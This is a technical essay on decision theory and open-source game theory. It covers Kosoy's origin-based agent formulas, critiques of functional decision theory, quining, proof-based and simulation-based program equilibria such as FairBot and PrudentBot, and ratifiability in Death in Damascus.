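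Formula 2 replaces A with "whatever P outputs", but Kosoy found that the link between the player's choice and the predictor's simulation can return. Suppose the player and the agent that the predictor simulates both use formula 2. If the player has enough computing power, it may suspect that P's output is an agent that reasons by formula 2. Assuming that this output takes one box is then evidence that the simulated agent does too. Taking one box is worth more than taking two if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 in the other box. The player may therefore take one box and get $1,000,000. Kosoy considers this a failure because P could have built an agent that took both boxes and got $1,001,000.

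In formula 3 the agent imagines that P outputs a table of answers. A table does no reasoning, so supposing that its answer is "one" gives no evidence about what an agent using the formula would do. But the table needs an entry for every possible input, and a 300-bit input has about 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Formula 1 also ranges over functions of this size.

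In formula 4, the options are programs instead of tables, which brings back the evaluation problem. The best program for P to output might be one that uses formula 4. To evaluate that program, the agent must work out what it would choose, but that program faces the same task. Formula 4' stops this regress with a time limit. The agent searches for time t and spends the rest of its time running the program it chooses. Each candidate waits for time t before it starts, so it has as much time to run in the agent's evaluation as it would in reality.

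Throughout this process the agent ignores its actual input, which Kosoy considers wasteful. Formula 5 optimizes only the answer to x and leaves the rest of the program open. Dai's 2009 algorithm also handled one input at a time, and formula 5 can fail in the same way, by getting only $10 in the coin game that rewards matching answers.

Formula 6 fills in the rest with A's own program, which requires a quine. When A sees heads, it now knows that the program answering on tails is A itself, making the same kind of calculation. Kosoy hoped that versions of an agent with the same utility function would coordinate in this way even if they see different inputs. She presents this coordination as something people often claim for UDT and offers no proof. Dai had given up much the same assumption in 2010.

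Kosoy could hardly have proved this, since nobody has defined the expectation in any of these formulas. Fallenstein pointed out that one can therefore argue about what the agents would do but cannot prove it, and urged her to specify the model in full. Kosoy agreed, and also admitted that no human programmer can write a formal model of themselves into an AI. She planned to replace P with a generic precursor, an average over all theories of physics that contain a formal description of the AI's hardware, with more weight on the simpler theories.

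### What identity by origin costs

Several readers objected that the reasoning behind the anti-Newcomb problem could be used against any algorithm. One imagined a world that destroys any computer as soon as it starts to run a given algorithm. Every algorithm does badly in some such world, so on this view a loss in one specially built problem is no reason to reject a theory. Kosoy replied that she wants a theory that does well in decision-determined problems, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent decides or would decide. The destructive world is not decision-determined, because it reacts to the algorithm itself.

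A decision-determined problem can still single out XDT. Suppose a predictor simulates XDT and fines the player $100 for making the same choice as the simulation. If XDT is deterministic, an XDT player always pays the fine, and an agent can avoid it by making the other choice. Kosoy addresses this by giving the agent random bits. If XDT picks between two actions by tossing a fair coin, every player matches the simulation half the time and expects to lose $50, so no other agent does better.

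A reader then suggested that the predictor could penalize a particular probability distribution over actions. Kosoy replied that if the problem names the distribution, the agent can choose another. She then found a harder case, in which the predictor runs many copies of the player and many of XDT and penalizes the player if the two groups choose actions with similar frequencies. Her remedy is for P to give the agent a random password before anyone copies the agent. All the agent's copies share the password, and the predictor cannot use it. The reader complained that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy answered that the remaining problems still include Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theory cannot handle. That is fair, but she has not shown that XDT is optimal for the remaining class, and each new restriction makes it harder to tell whether the class is natural or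 just consists of the problems XDT can solve.

Another worry was that an agent that identifies itself by origin would stop cooperating with its copies. Such cooperation is one of the main attractions of quining in games between programs. Kosoy thinks the agent would still cooperate where it should. If two agents have matching precursors, supposing that one precursor outputs a cooperator implies that the other does too. An agent using formula 4' can also cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent, by choosing a UDT agent as π. Kosoy counted this in favour of 4', since her other variants did not seem to have this property. But P has no reason to build an agent that cooperates with a copy that exists only by coincidence.

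Dai connected this to an older puzzle. Two UDT agents are in a game, and a designer adds a third player. Two of the three, drawn at random, then play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. Each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $6 and the other player gets nothing. If the designer adds another UDT agent, all three cooperate and her agent gets $5 when it plays. If she adds a defector, each UDT agent still expects $2.50 from cooperating and only $1 from defecting, so they cooperate and the defector gets $6. Kosoy's agent would take the designer as its precursor and defect. Dai meant the game as a model of an AI that meets an alien AI in space and must decide whether to arm itself. He observed that the choice would then depend on how closely the AI thinks its own designers' decisions match those of the aliens.

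Dai also pointed out that the successor may have more computing power than its precursor, which seems to me the most serious difficulty for the formulas without quining. Running P is an ordinary calculation that ends, so such a successor can run it, see which program it outputs, and know that every other supposition about P's output is false. An agent that identifies itself by its source code is somewhat protected from this problem, because it would never finish if it tried to learn its output by running itself.

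Kosoy suggested that the agent calculate its expectations with only as much computing power as P had, since P cannot simulate itself, and use the rest to search through more candidates. She thought this might also help with the case Slepnev and Nesov could not solve, in which an agent traces a simple predictor's steps, learns the prediction and takes both boxes. If the predictor is at least as powerful as P, the limited calculation does not have enough computing power to trace those steps. She ended her reply to Dai by saying she needed to think more about it.

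### Could a different quine do better?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism again identifies the agent by its source code, and Kosoy later suggested how such an agent could still win in the anti-Newcomb problem. A self-referential definition can have more than one solution, so many different programs may count as UDT agents, each with its own quine. The predictor has to run a particular one, UDT1, while the player can be UDT2, which applies the same theory but has different source code. UDT1 does worse than a causal decision theorist in this problem, but UDT2 might do just as well as the causal decision theorist.

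UDT2 would have to treat the prediction as unaffected by its own choice. An infra-Bayesian agent could do this if its prior did not relate the outputs of the two programs. UDT2 would then judge each action by its worst case, in which UDT1 takes both boxes and the opaque box is empty. In that case, taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000, so UDT2 takes both. But UDT1 faces an ordinary Newcomb problem and takes one box, so UDT2 collects $1,001,000.

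But it would be strange for a good reasoner to regard the outputs as unrelated, since both programs apply the same theory to the same boxes. If UDT2 notices this and uses ordinary probabilities, a correlation of one part in a thousand is enough to make it take one box. To support the suggestion, someone would have to specify a prior under which the two quines choose differently, and show that UDT2 still takes one box in the ordinary problem when the predictor runs a rewritten version of UDT2. Meeting one of these demands makes the other harder to meet. Nesov's predictor used a program B that looked nothing like A but gave the same answer, and an agent that can recognise itself in B will probably recognise itself in UDT1 too.

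Someone would also have to specify which quine to use. A builder who knows that the predictor runs UDT1 can install UDT2, but another predictor may run UDT2. If the advice is to install whichever quine does best given how the predictor works, the builder is already doing what Kosoy wanted the precursor to do. She suggested the idea only as a possibility.

### Which programs count as the same?

Defenders of functional decision theory usually speak of algorithms rather than source code. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares say that an agent and its twin run the same algorithm, so an agent that controls the output of its own algorithm also controls what the twin does. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill objects that there is no real fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. He imagines an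 ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. The foreign calculator might be running a different algorithm that computes the negatives of our answers, or it might be running the same algorithm in a country that uses the minus sign to mark positive numbers.

One reply is that it makes no difference, because anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows. I think that is right about the calculators, but it gives up the idea that the agent controls whatever is the same as itself. The reply then depends on how much one output reveals about another, which can be a matter of degree and can depend on what the agent already knows.

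Comparing source code is a precise test, but it is too strict. Adding a comment to a program changes its text, but a predictor who runs the version with the comment still predicts the agent perfectly. Comparing policies is too lenient. Suppose the predictor runs the program "return one" for every player. An agent that takes one box has the same policy as that program, but the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, so the agent should take both. Nesov's test, in which an agent looks for a proof that another program's answer equals its own, gives the right result in both cases. The comment doesn't affect such a proof, and the agent cannot prove in advance that its answer equals that of "return one", because that would prove what it is about to do. However, the result depends on how long a proof the agent can find.

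MacAskill has two further objections, both of which depend on whether the predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent. He argues that functional decision theory fails to take one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, and that its advice can change with arbitrarily small changes to the world. A predictor who goes by a person's home town instead of modelling how the person thinks does not run the agent's algorithm, so the agent takes both boxes. If she gradually replaces her statistics with a simulation, at some point she starts to run the algorithm, and the agent switches to one box.

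How bad the switch is depends on whether sameness comes in degrees. If it does, the agent switches when the link between choice and prediction reaches one part in a thousand. Both options are worth the same there, so a small error about the link's strength hardly matters. If sameness is all or nothing and the predictor is perfect, taking both boxes is $1,000 better when the predictor's computation doesn't count as the same as the agent's and $999,000 worse when it does, and a tiny difference in how the predictor computes decides which case applies.

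In the best-known case from MacAskill's critique, an agent can take the left box, where it sees a bomb that will burn it to death, or pay $100 to take the empty right box. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because her simulation of the agent took the right box. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box, because if its algorithm returned "left", the simulation would have done so too and there would be no bomb. Defenders reply that nearly everyone who follows this policy saves $100, and that the victim has lost an extremely favourable bet. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb and knows for certain that the right box is better.

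In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) gives an example in which the theory defines the self too broadly. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends that he have children.

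This resembles the anti-Newcomb problem, because an earlier decision by someone else who uses the theory determines what the agent can get. Identifying himself by source code would help the son only if his father's program differed enough from his own. Identifying himself by origin would help more directly. His father had already decided to have a child, whatever kind of son he produced, so the son can remain childless without putting his own existence in doubt.

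Schwarz asks which decision rule an engineer should give an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. This is close to Kosoy's question about the precursor, but Schwarz draws a different lesson. If someone punishes agents for using functional decision theory, the engineer should build something else. In a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist that cares about others. An agent that cares about its clone's prison sentence as much as its own never does worse by staying silent in a prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't have to decide whether the clone is the same program.

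He also asks what else should change when we suppose that the theory gives a different answer to one problem, and whether we may hold its answers to other problems fixed. Kosoy's formula 6 holds them fixed by adding one instruction to the front of the program and leaving the rest alone. But the supposition is still just as impossible if P is deterministic, because mathematics already determines what P outputs, just as it determines what A outputs.

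### Can an agent check that the text is its own?

An agent that identifies itself by its source code needs the right source code, and an out-of-date template could lead it to choose badly. Suppose A's template produces the text of an older version, and A cannot tell that the two versions give the same answer. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs A, so A would find that the older version's choice has no effect, take both boxes and get $1,000.

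Readers of Dai's 2009 post on LessWrong asked whether an agent could detect such an error. They wanted an agent that outputs "yes" if the text S it holds is its real source code, and "no" if someone replaces S with another text S' and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. The reader who posed the problem concluded that no agent can do this without outside help. The agent can build its text from a template and compare the result with a text someone gives it, but if the two texts differ, it cannot tell which is wrong. Someone could also replace the whole agent with a program that always outputs "yes", which would remove the check.

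The outside help would be a device that reads the agent's code and reports it. The constant that Jones and his colleagues added to their language does this, so a programmer using that language can add a comment without updating a template. But the agent then relies on the interpreter to report the code correctly, and it cannot check the interpreter from inside. Kosoy's agents face a similar problem if they avoid quining, since each needs a correct description of its precursor.

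### Agents that do not know their code

People have no such text to check. Another participant in the discussion wondered whether quining was only a stopgap, and proposed that "I choose A" should mean that everything with the same experiences and memories chooses A. Someone replied that two people could share all their experiences and memories while one of them had a hidden piece of software that made him defect. The same person suggested looking at the reasoning that leads to a choice, and asking whether it would occur to the other person and whether he would find it convincing. That reasoning has to refer to a copy of itself in the other person's mind, so something like a quine is still present.

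Dai does not know how to apply UDT to people, who lack their own source code. He still counts this as an unsolved problem, and it makes him somewhat suspicious of the whole approach. He prefers source code to a physical description because it gives "the consequences of my doing X" a precise meaning, which is the logical consequences of the statement "S outputs X". He also argues that even a superintelligence could not know every detail of itself as a physical system. A critic replied that a decision might be a vague concept, and that people can ask what to expect if their brain goes through the process they call "deciding to do X". This requires no source code, but it gives no exact rule for telling which other brains go through the same process.

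Kosoy intended her formulas without quining partly for agents that cannot read their own code. These formulas would not help most people much, because a person has no formal description of a precursor either.

Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, distinguishes a person from their decision algorithm. He imagines a predictor called Omicron who cannot work out what someone will draw but can easily tell whether they will take one box. Omicron's model leaves out details such as the wind on the person's face and their recent train of thought, but it may still contain the procedure by which they decide a simple, abstract problem. On Soares's view, this procedure controls the prediction. A person who reduces Newcomb's problem to its bare structure before deciding can therefore match Omicron's model without knowing their own source code. If they let the wind on their face influence the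 choice, they may be running a procedure that Omicron did not model.

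## What does quining contribute when programs play games with each other?

When two programs can read each other's source code before they act, each is both the agent and the predictor in Newcomb's problem. In a program game, each player's only choice is which program to submit. Each program then receives the other's source code and returns an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs.

The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players face only once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

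| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. If people choose these actions directly, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. (A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own.) Both players then get 1, although each would have got 2 if neither had defected.

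According to an old argument for cooperating, two perfectly rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. Hofstadter called this superrationality. The argument depends on how alike the players are. People can only guess at this, but a program in a program game can inspect its opponent. The person who submits the program doesn't need an unusual decision theory either. Her opponent's program reads the text she submits, so her choice of text causes its reaction, and even a causal decision theorist takes that into account.

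### Cooperating with an exact copy

A program with the instruction "cooperate if the other program is this one" runs into the reference problem, because it must contain its own text to compare with its opponent's. R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) independently solved this by quining. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory. Later authors called such programs CliqueBots.

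The Python template from earlier gives a CliqueBot in three lines, provided the game stores the opponent's text under the name other:

```
t = 't = %r\nsrc = t %% t\nprint("C" if other == src else "D")'
src = t % t
print("C" if other == src else "D")
```

The third line compares the program's own text with the opponent's. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the texts no longer match and the other player's CliqueBot defects, so neither player gains by switching.

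Only the reference problem arises here. The program never runs its opponent or itself, so there is no infinite regress, and it doesn't need to predict what either of them will do.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, turned the idea into a general theory. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player would do better by submitting a different program. His own version of CliqueBot is shorter:

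```
IF P1 = P2 THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

His programming language provides the names P1 and P2 for the two submitted texts. This program does not need a quine or refer to itself, because it only checks whether the two texts are equal. The language has no loops, so every program in it halts.

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs program equilibria can produce. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the other player can always defect. He proved that a program equilibrium can produce a combination of payoffs if and only if the players could get it by choosing strategies independently, possibly at random, and everyone gets at least her threat point. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates three times in four, they average 1.5 and 2.25. Both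 payoffs are above 1, so some program equilibrium produces them.

To prove this, Tennenholtz has everyone submit the same program. It lists the agreed strategy for each player and the strategies that hold any deviator to her threat point. The program compares each player's text with its own, which it can refer to as MY PROGRAM in the language Tennenholtz uses. If player 3's text differs, for example, it plays its part in punishing player 3. If all the texts match, it plays its agreed strategy. Results of this type, known as folk theorems, usually concern repeated games, where players can punish a deviation in later rounds. Here the game is played only once, but the programs can still punish a deviation because they can read it in the deviator's text.

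The theorem doesn't imply that programs will cooperate, because two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium. A player who replaces her program still faces a defector, so she gains nothing by switching.

Quining is necessary only if the game gives a program its opponent's text and nothing else. When the game supplies both texts, quining is less reliable than using MY PROGRAM, which is always up to date. If the template in the Python CliqueBot is out of date, two exact copies fail to recognise each other and defect.

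A CliqueBot cooperates with almost no other programs, even when its self-reference works perfectly. Critch points out that two programs with the same strategy will both defect if one contains an extra, irrelevant comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such agents to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could include a list of acceptable texts, but for two programs to cooperate, their programmers would have to anticipate each other's code.

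The economist Mikio Nakayama proposed a program that recognises its kin as well as its copies. Two programs count as kin under some fixed equivalence relation, and he used the recursion theorem to prove that some program cooperates with all its kin. A program must be able to check the relation. "Differs only in its comments" would qualify, but Rice's theorem rules out "computes the same policy", the relation one would most like to use.

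### Cooperating with a cooperator

Players care about what the other program does, not how it is written, so a better strategy might be "cooperate if the other program cooperates with me". The obvious way to implement this is to run the opponent's program on one's own text and copy the result. That works against programs that always cooperate and programs that always defect.

When two programs each choose an action by running the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. Quining gives every program in the chain the source code it needs, but none of them ever returns an action.

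The definitions also don't settle what the action should be. If two programs copy each other, their actions x and y must satisfy x = y, which both mutual cooperation and mutual defection do. If a copier meets a contrarian, which does the opposite of what its opponent would do, the equations are x = y and y = not x, and no pair of actions satisfies both. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, proposed looking for combinations of actions that satisfy all the programs at once. Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such combinations or none, so the proposal does not amount to an algorithm.

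Their own program, FairBot, searches for a proof instead:

```
FairBot(other):
    cooperate if PA proves that other cooperates with FairBot
    otherwise defect
```

FairBot has to refer to itself in the sentence it tries to prove, and the diagonal lemma makes this possible. If PA proves only true sentences, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

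Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first showed, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. The argument is the same as for the earlier program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it will. PA can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

The two programs need not be copies. Let FairBot1 and FairBot2 be different implementations, let A be the sentence that FairBot1 cooperates with FairBot2, and let B be the sentence that FairBot2 cooperates with FairBot1:

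```
1.  □A → B                       FairBot2 acts on a proof of A
2.  □B → A                       FairBot1 acts on a proof of B
3.  □(A and B) → (□A and □B)     a proof of both gives a proof of each
4.  □(A and B) → (A and B)       from 1, 2 and 3
5.  A and B                      from 4, by Löb's theorem
```

The derivation uses only what each program does when it has a proof, so it still works if the programs are in different languages or number their formulas differently. One FairBot can even search for proofs in PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the statement that PA is inconsistent.

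Two FairBots cooperate, even though mutual defection looked equally consistent, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Swapping the two actions gives a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, this program defects against its own copy. In both cases, Löb's theorem implies that the programs take the action that requires a proof, which is how the proof-based approach solves the consistency problem.

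FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues argue against seeing this as a virtue, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could mutate and put him in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, and nobody thinks he should infect his friends in return.

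Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which makes a further check:

```
PrudentBot(other):
    cooperate if PA proves that other cooperates with PrudentBot
         and PA+1 proves that other defects against DefectBot
    otherwise defect
```

DefectBot always defects, and PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against CooperateBot. It needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and proving that PA has no proof of a false statement requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA itself can't do. If both lines used PA, PrudentBot would not cooperate even with its own copy.

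Neither program can run as defined here. If no suitable proof exists, FairBot's search through all proofs never ends, so it would never defect. LaVictoire and colleagues give their agents an oracle that reports whether a proof exists, which assumes that the evaluation problem is already solved.

### Searching for proofs of limited length

Critch replaced the oracle with a limit on proof length. His FairBot_k looks only for proofs shorter than k characters and defects if it finds none, so it always halts. When k is too small for any useful proof, two copies defect against each other. When k is enormous, say 10^100, they cooperate, even though a proof that the search succeeds would seem to need more characters than the search allows. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them, like Critch himself, at first expected the two copies to defect.

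He proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose that PA proves the following for all k at once:

```
if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)
```

Then there is some number K such that PA proves p(k) for every k greater than K. (Critch works in an extension of PA that writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations, so that proofs do not become long merely because they mention large numbers.)

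Here p(k) is the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". The theorem gives one fixed-length proof of p(k) for every k above K. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number into the proof. For k = 10^100, the number has 333 binary digits, while the search allows 10^100 characters. The proof fits within this limit because it uses general facts about the search instead of reproducing it.

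Critch's result also covers programs with different code. An agent is fair if it cooperates whenever a proof within its length limit shows that its opponent will cooperate, and if it raises that limit for opponents with longer code. Any two fair agents cooperate once their limits are large enough.

This solves the evaluation problem in principle, but such searches take far too long for anyone to determine the outcomes by running the programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead proves theorems about the outcomes and checks the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but this does not make the proofs less reliable, because Lean checks every step.

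They also settled an open question about how two programs with the same limit k play each other. DupocBot, which is essentially FairBot_k, defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. In the proof system they use, "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable symbols, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other. Applying it to the match therefore gives the same match with the players' seats exchanged and each program's action reversed, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k.

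CupodBot thus gets 0 because the statement "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", though true, has no proof within the limit. DupocBot defects only because its own search fails, and Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of such a failure may be longer than the search allows. They construct a program that looks for a proof, within k symbols, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and PA would have proved something false. The program therefore defects because its search fails, and the true statement that it defects has no proof within k symbols.

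This matters for any program that needs to know what its opponent does by default. PrudentBot does, because it checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and an opponent like FairBot does so only after a failed search. The unbounded PrudentBot solves this by using stronger axioms, but with bounded proofs it needs a higher limit instead. The outcomes of some apparently simple matches are still unknown, such as DupocBot against a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. If DupocBot plays with the same limit, both programs cooperate if a certain proof fits within that limit. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and the other program cooperates. Whether the proof fits depends on an unsolved question about how long a proof must be to show that no contradiction has a proof of n symbols or fewer.

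### Simulating with a chance of stopping

Proof search also has a practical drawback. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program such as a large neural network, even though running it is easy. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, went back to simulation and changed one detail:

```
with probability ε:   cooperate
otherwise:            run the opponent's program on this program's text
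                      and copy its action
```

The program still needs its own text to give to the opponent, but a programming language can supply that. In the Python version in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, the program is an object that its code can refer to as `self`, and the code passes `self` to the opponent.

Suppose two of these programs meet and ε = 0.1. The first cooperates outright with probability 0.1. Otherwise it simulates the second, which also cooperates outright with probability 0.1, and so on. The chain has exactly n runs with probability 0.9^(n−1) × 0.1, so its average length is 1/ε = 10 runs, including the original. A chain of more than 50 runs occurs about once in 200 games. The chain ends with probability 1, and its last run always cooperates. Each earlier run copies the move of the run it simulated, so both players cooperate every time.

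The random stop also removes the ambiguity that troubled the simple copiers. Let x and y now be the two programs' probabilities of cooperating:

```
x = ε + (1 - ε) × y
y = ε + (1 - ε) × x
```

Any x = y is a solution when ε = 0, but x = y = 1 is the only solution when ε > 0. This single change to the program solves both the evaluation problem and the consistency problem, and it requires only the ability to run a program.

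The drawback is that the program is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it cooperates one time in ten, so it averages 0.9 instead of 1. DefectBot averages 1.2, still well below the 2 its author could have had by cooperating. An opponent that cooperates with probability q earns 1.2 + 0.8q against this program, so it does best by always cooperating. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is an equilibrium as long as ε is at most one half.

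*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, shows that a simulating program of this type and a program that searches for proofs form a cooperative equilibrium. Suppose PA proves that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot cooperates, and so does the simulating program, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. As before, it follows by Löb's theorem that both programs cooperate.

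With three players, the simulations may never end. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 1.8 further runs on average, so the simulations tend to multiply faster than they stop. The probability h that the whole process ends must satisfy h = 0.1 + 0.9h², and the solution that applies is h = 1/9, so the programs never reach a decision in eight games out of nine.

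*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program set a limit at the start on how deep its simulations may go. The program reads a sequence of random numbers until it reaches one below ε, and its depth is the number of entries before that one. It then runs the other programs on the same sequence with some opening entries removed, so they have smaller depths. At depth 0, a program acts without simulating any others. The result resembles a repeated game played entirely in simulation, with each depth as a round. A program can respond to everything that happened in earlier rounds but can't determine whether its own round is the real one. Many of these simulations are duplicates, and a program that doesn't store their results has an infinite expected running time, even though it halts with probability 1. If it stores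 them, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially as ε shrinks.

The payoffs such programs can sustain depend on whether they share their random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that do. Simulation can then sustain any combination of payoffs that gives every player more than her threat point, including combinations that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

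If each program has only its own random numbers, the programs can't reach some of these equilibria. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. If one runs off while the others cooperate, he gets 14 and they get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a thief, but if two pirates each hire one, everybody gets 9. The threat of two lawyers should deter theft, and Tennenholtz's programs can use this threat because they detect immediately when a program's text has changed.

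Suppose, however, that the pirates' programs only simulate each other, and that pirate 1 submits a program that runs off three times in four. It decides by a random draw that stays the same in all the simulations that another program runs in one game. Each of the other two programs then detects him running off at most three times in four. They detect this independently, so both hire lawyers at most nine times in sixteen. Pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than his honest share. If the others respond by running off themselves, he still averages about 10.66.

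Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates, if we exclude programs that punish others by refusing to halt. Pirate 1 can cooperate except in games where his simulations go beyond a certain depth, and another pirate notices these defections only when his own simulations go at least one level deeper. The others must reach that greater depth often enough to deter pirate 1, but then pirate 2 can defect at that depth alone, and so on, so no choice of depths deters everyone.

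The Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this difficulty because its payoffs are additive. A player gets 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if she cooperates, so her expected payoff depends only on how often each player cooperates, not on whether they do so at the same time. For additive games with any number of players, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that does not require shared randomness. They leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can reach in other games.

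## What happens when the best action depends on how likely the agent is to take it?

A choice can depend on itself even if no program appears in its own definition, as long as the value of each action varies with how likely the agent is to take it. Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave the standard example, known as Death in Damascus, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. He dies if he is in the city named in Death's appointment book, which someone compiled weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer, and if he expects to stay, Aleppo looks safer for the same reason.

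Let p be the man's probability that he will stay in Damascus. Say that survival is worth 10 and death 0, and that he trusts the predictions completely, so his probability that the book says Damascus is also p. Causal decision theory treats the book as fixed when it compares the two cities:

```
value of Damascus  =  10 × (1 - p)
value of Aleppo    =  10 × p
```

If p is 0.9, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 9, so he has reason to leave. If p is 0.1, he has reason to stay. The values are equal only when p = 1 − p, so p is one half. No program could satisfy A() = 1 − A() because it was not allowed to output one half, but a probability can be one half.

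Now suppose the journey costs 1:

```
10 × (1 - p)  =  10 × p - 1,    so    p = 0.55
```

Each city is then worth 4.5. The man must think he is slightly more likely to stay than leave, because only the extra danger in Damascus can offset the cost of the trip. If the trip cost more than 10, staying would be better at every p, so the best action would no longer depend on p.

Updateless decision theory avoids the circularity by letting the prediction vary with the policy. If the man cannot randomise, always staying yields 0 and always travelling yields −1, so he stays. If he can randomise, and Death knows his probability p of staying but not how the draw will come out, his average payoff peaks at 4.5125, when p = 0.525. At the balanced value of 0.55, which gives him no reason to change his mind, he averages 4.5. The gap between these two values of p is much larger in other problems.

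### Ratifiable choices

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced a test for choices that survive being believed in. As Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, puts it informally, a ratifiable act is one "that is optimal if chosen". More exactly:

```
A is ratifiable if and only if
U(A | A)  ≥  U(B | A)   for every alternative B
```

U(B | A) is the expected utility of B, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have if it learned it would do A. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that learns it will take one box expects $990,000 from taking one box and $991,000 from taking both, so taking one box is not ratifiable. An agent that learns it will take both expects $10,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so taking both is ratifiable.

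Jeffrey hoped that ratifiability would make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, he later conceded that it does not always do so. In Death in Damascus, neither city is a ratifiable choice, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is ratifiable if Death cannot foresee how it lands.

Skyrms also modelled deliberation as a gradual change in the agent's beliefs about what it will do. The agent compares its options, raises the probability of the better one a little, adjusts its other beliefs to match, and compares again. A simple rule of this kind for the man in Damascus, with no travel cost, is

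```
new p  =  p + k × (value of Damascus - value of Aleppo)
```

With k = 0.02 and a starting value of 0.8, p goes to 0.68, 0.608 and 0.565, approaching 0.5. With k = 0.1, p alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that continuous deliberation always reaches equilibrium in this problem, while deliberation in separate steps may oscillate unless the adjustments shrink.

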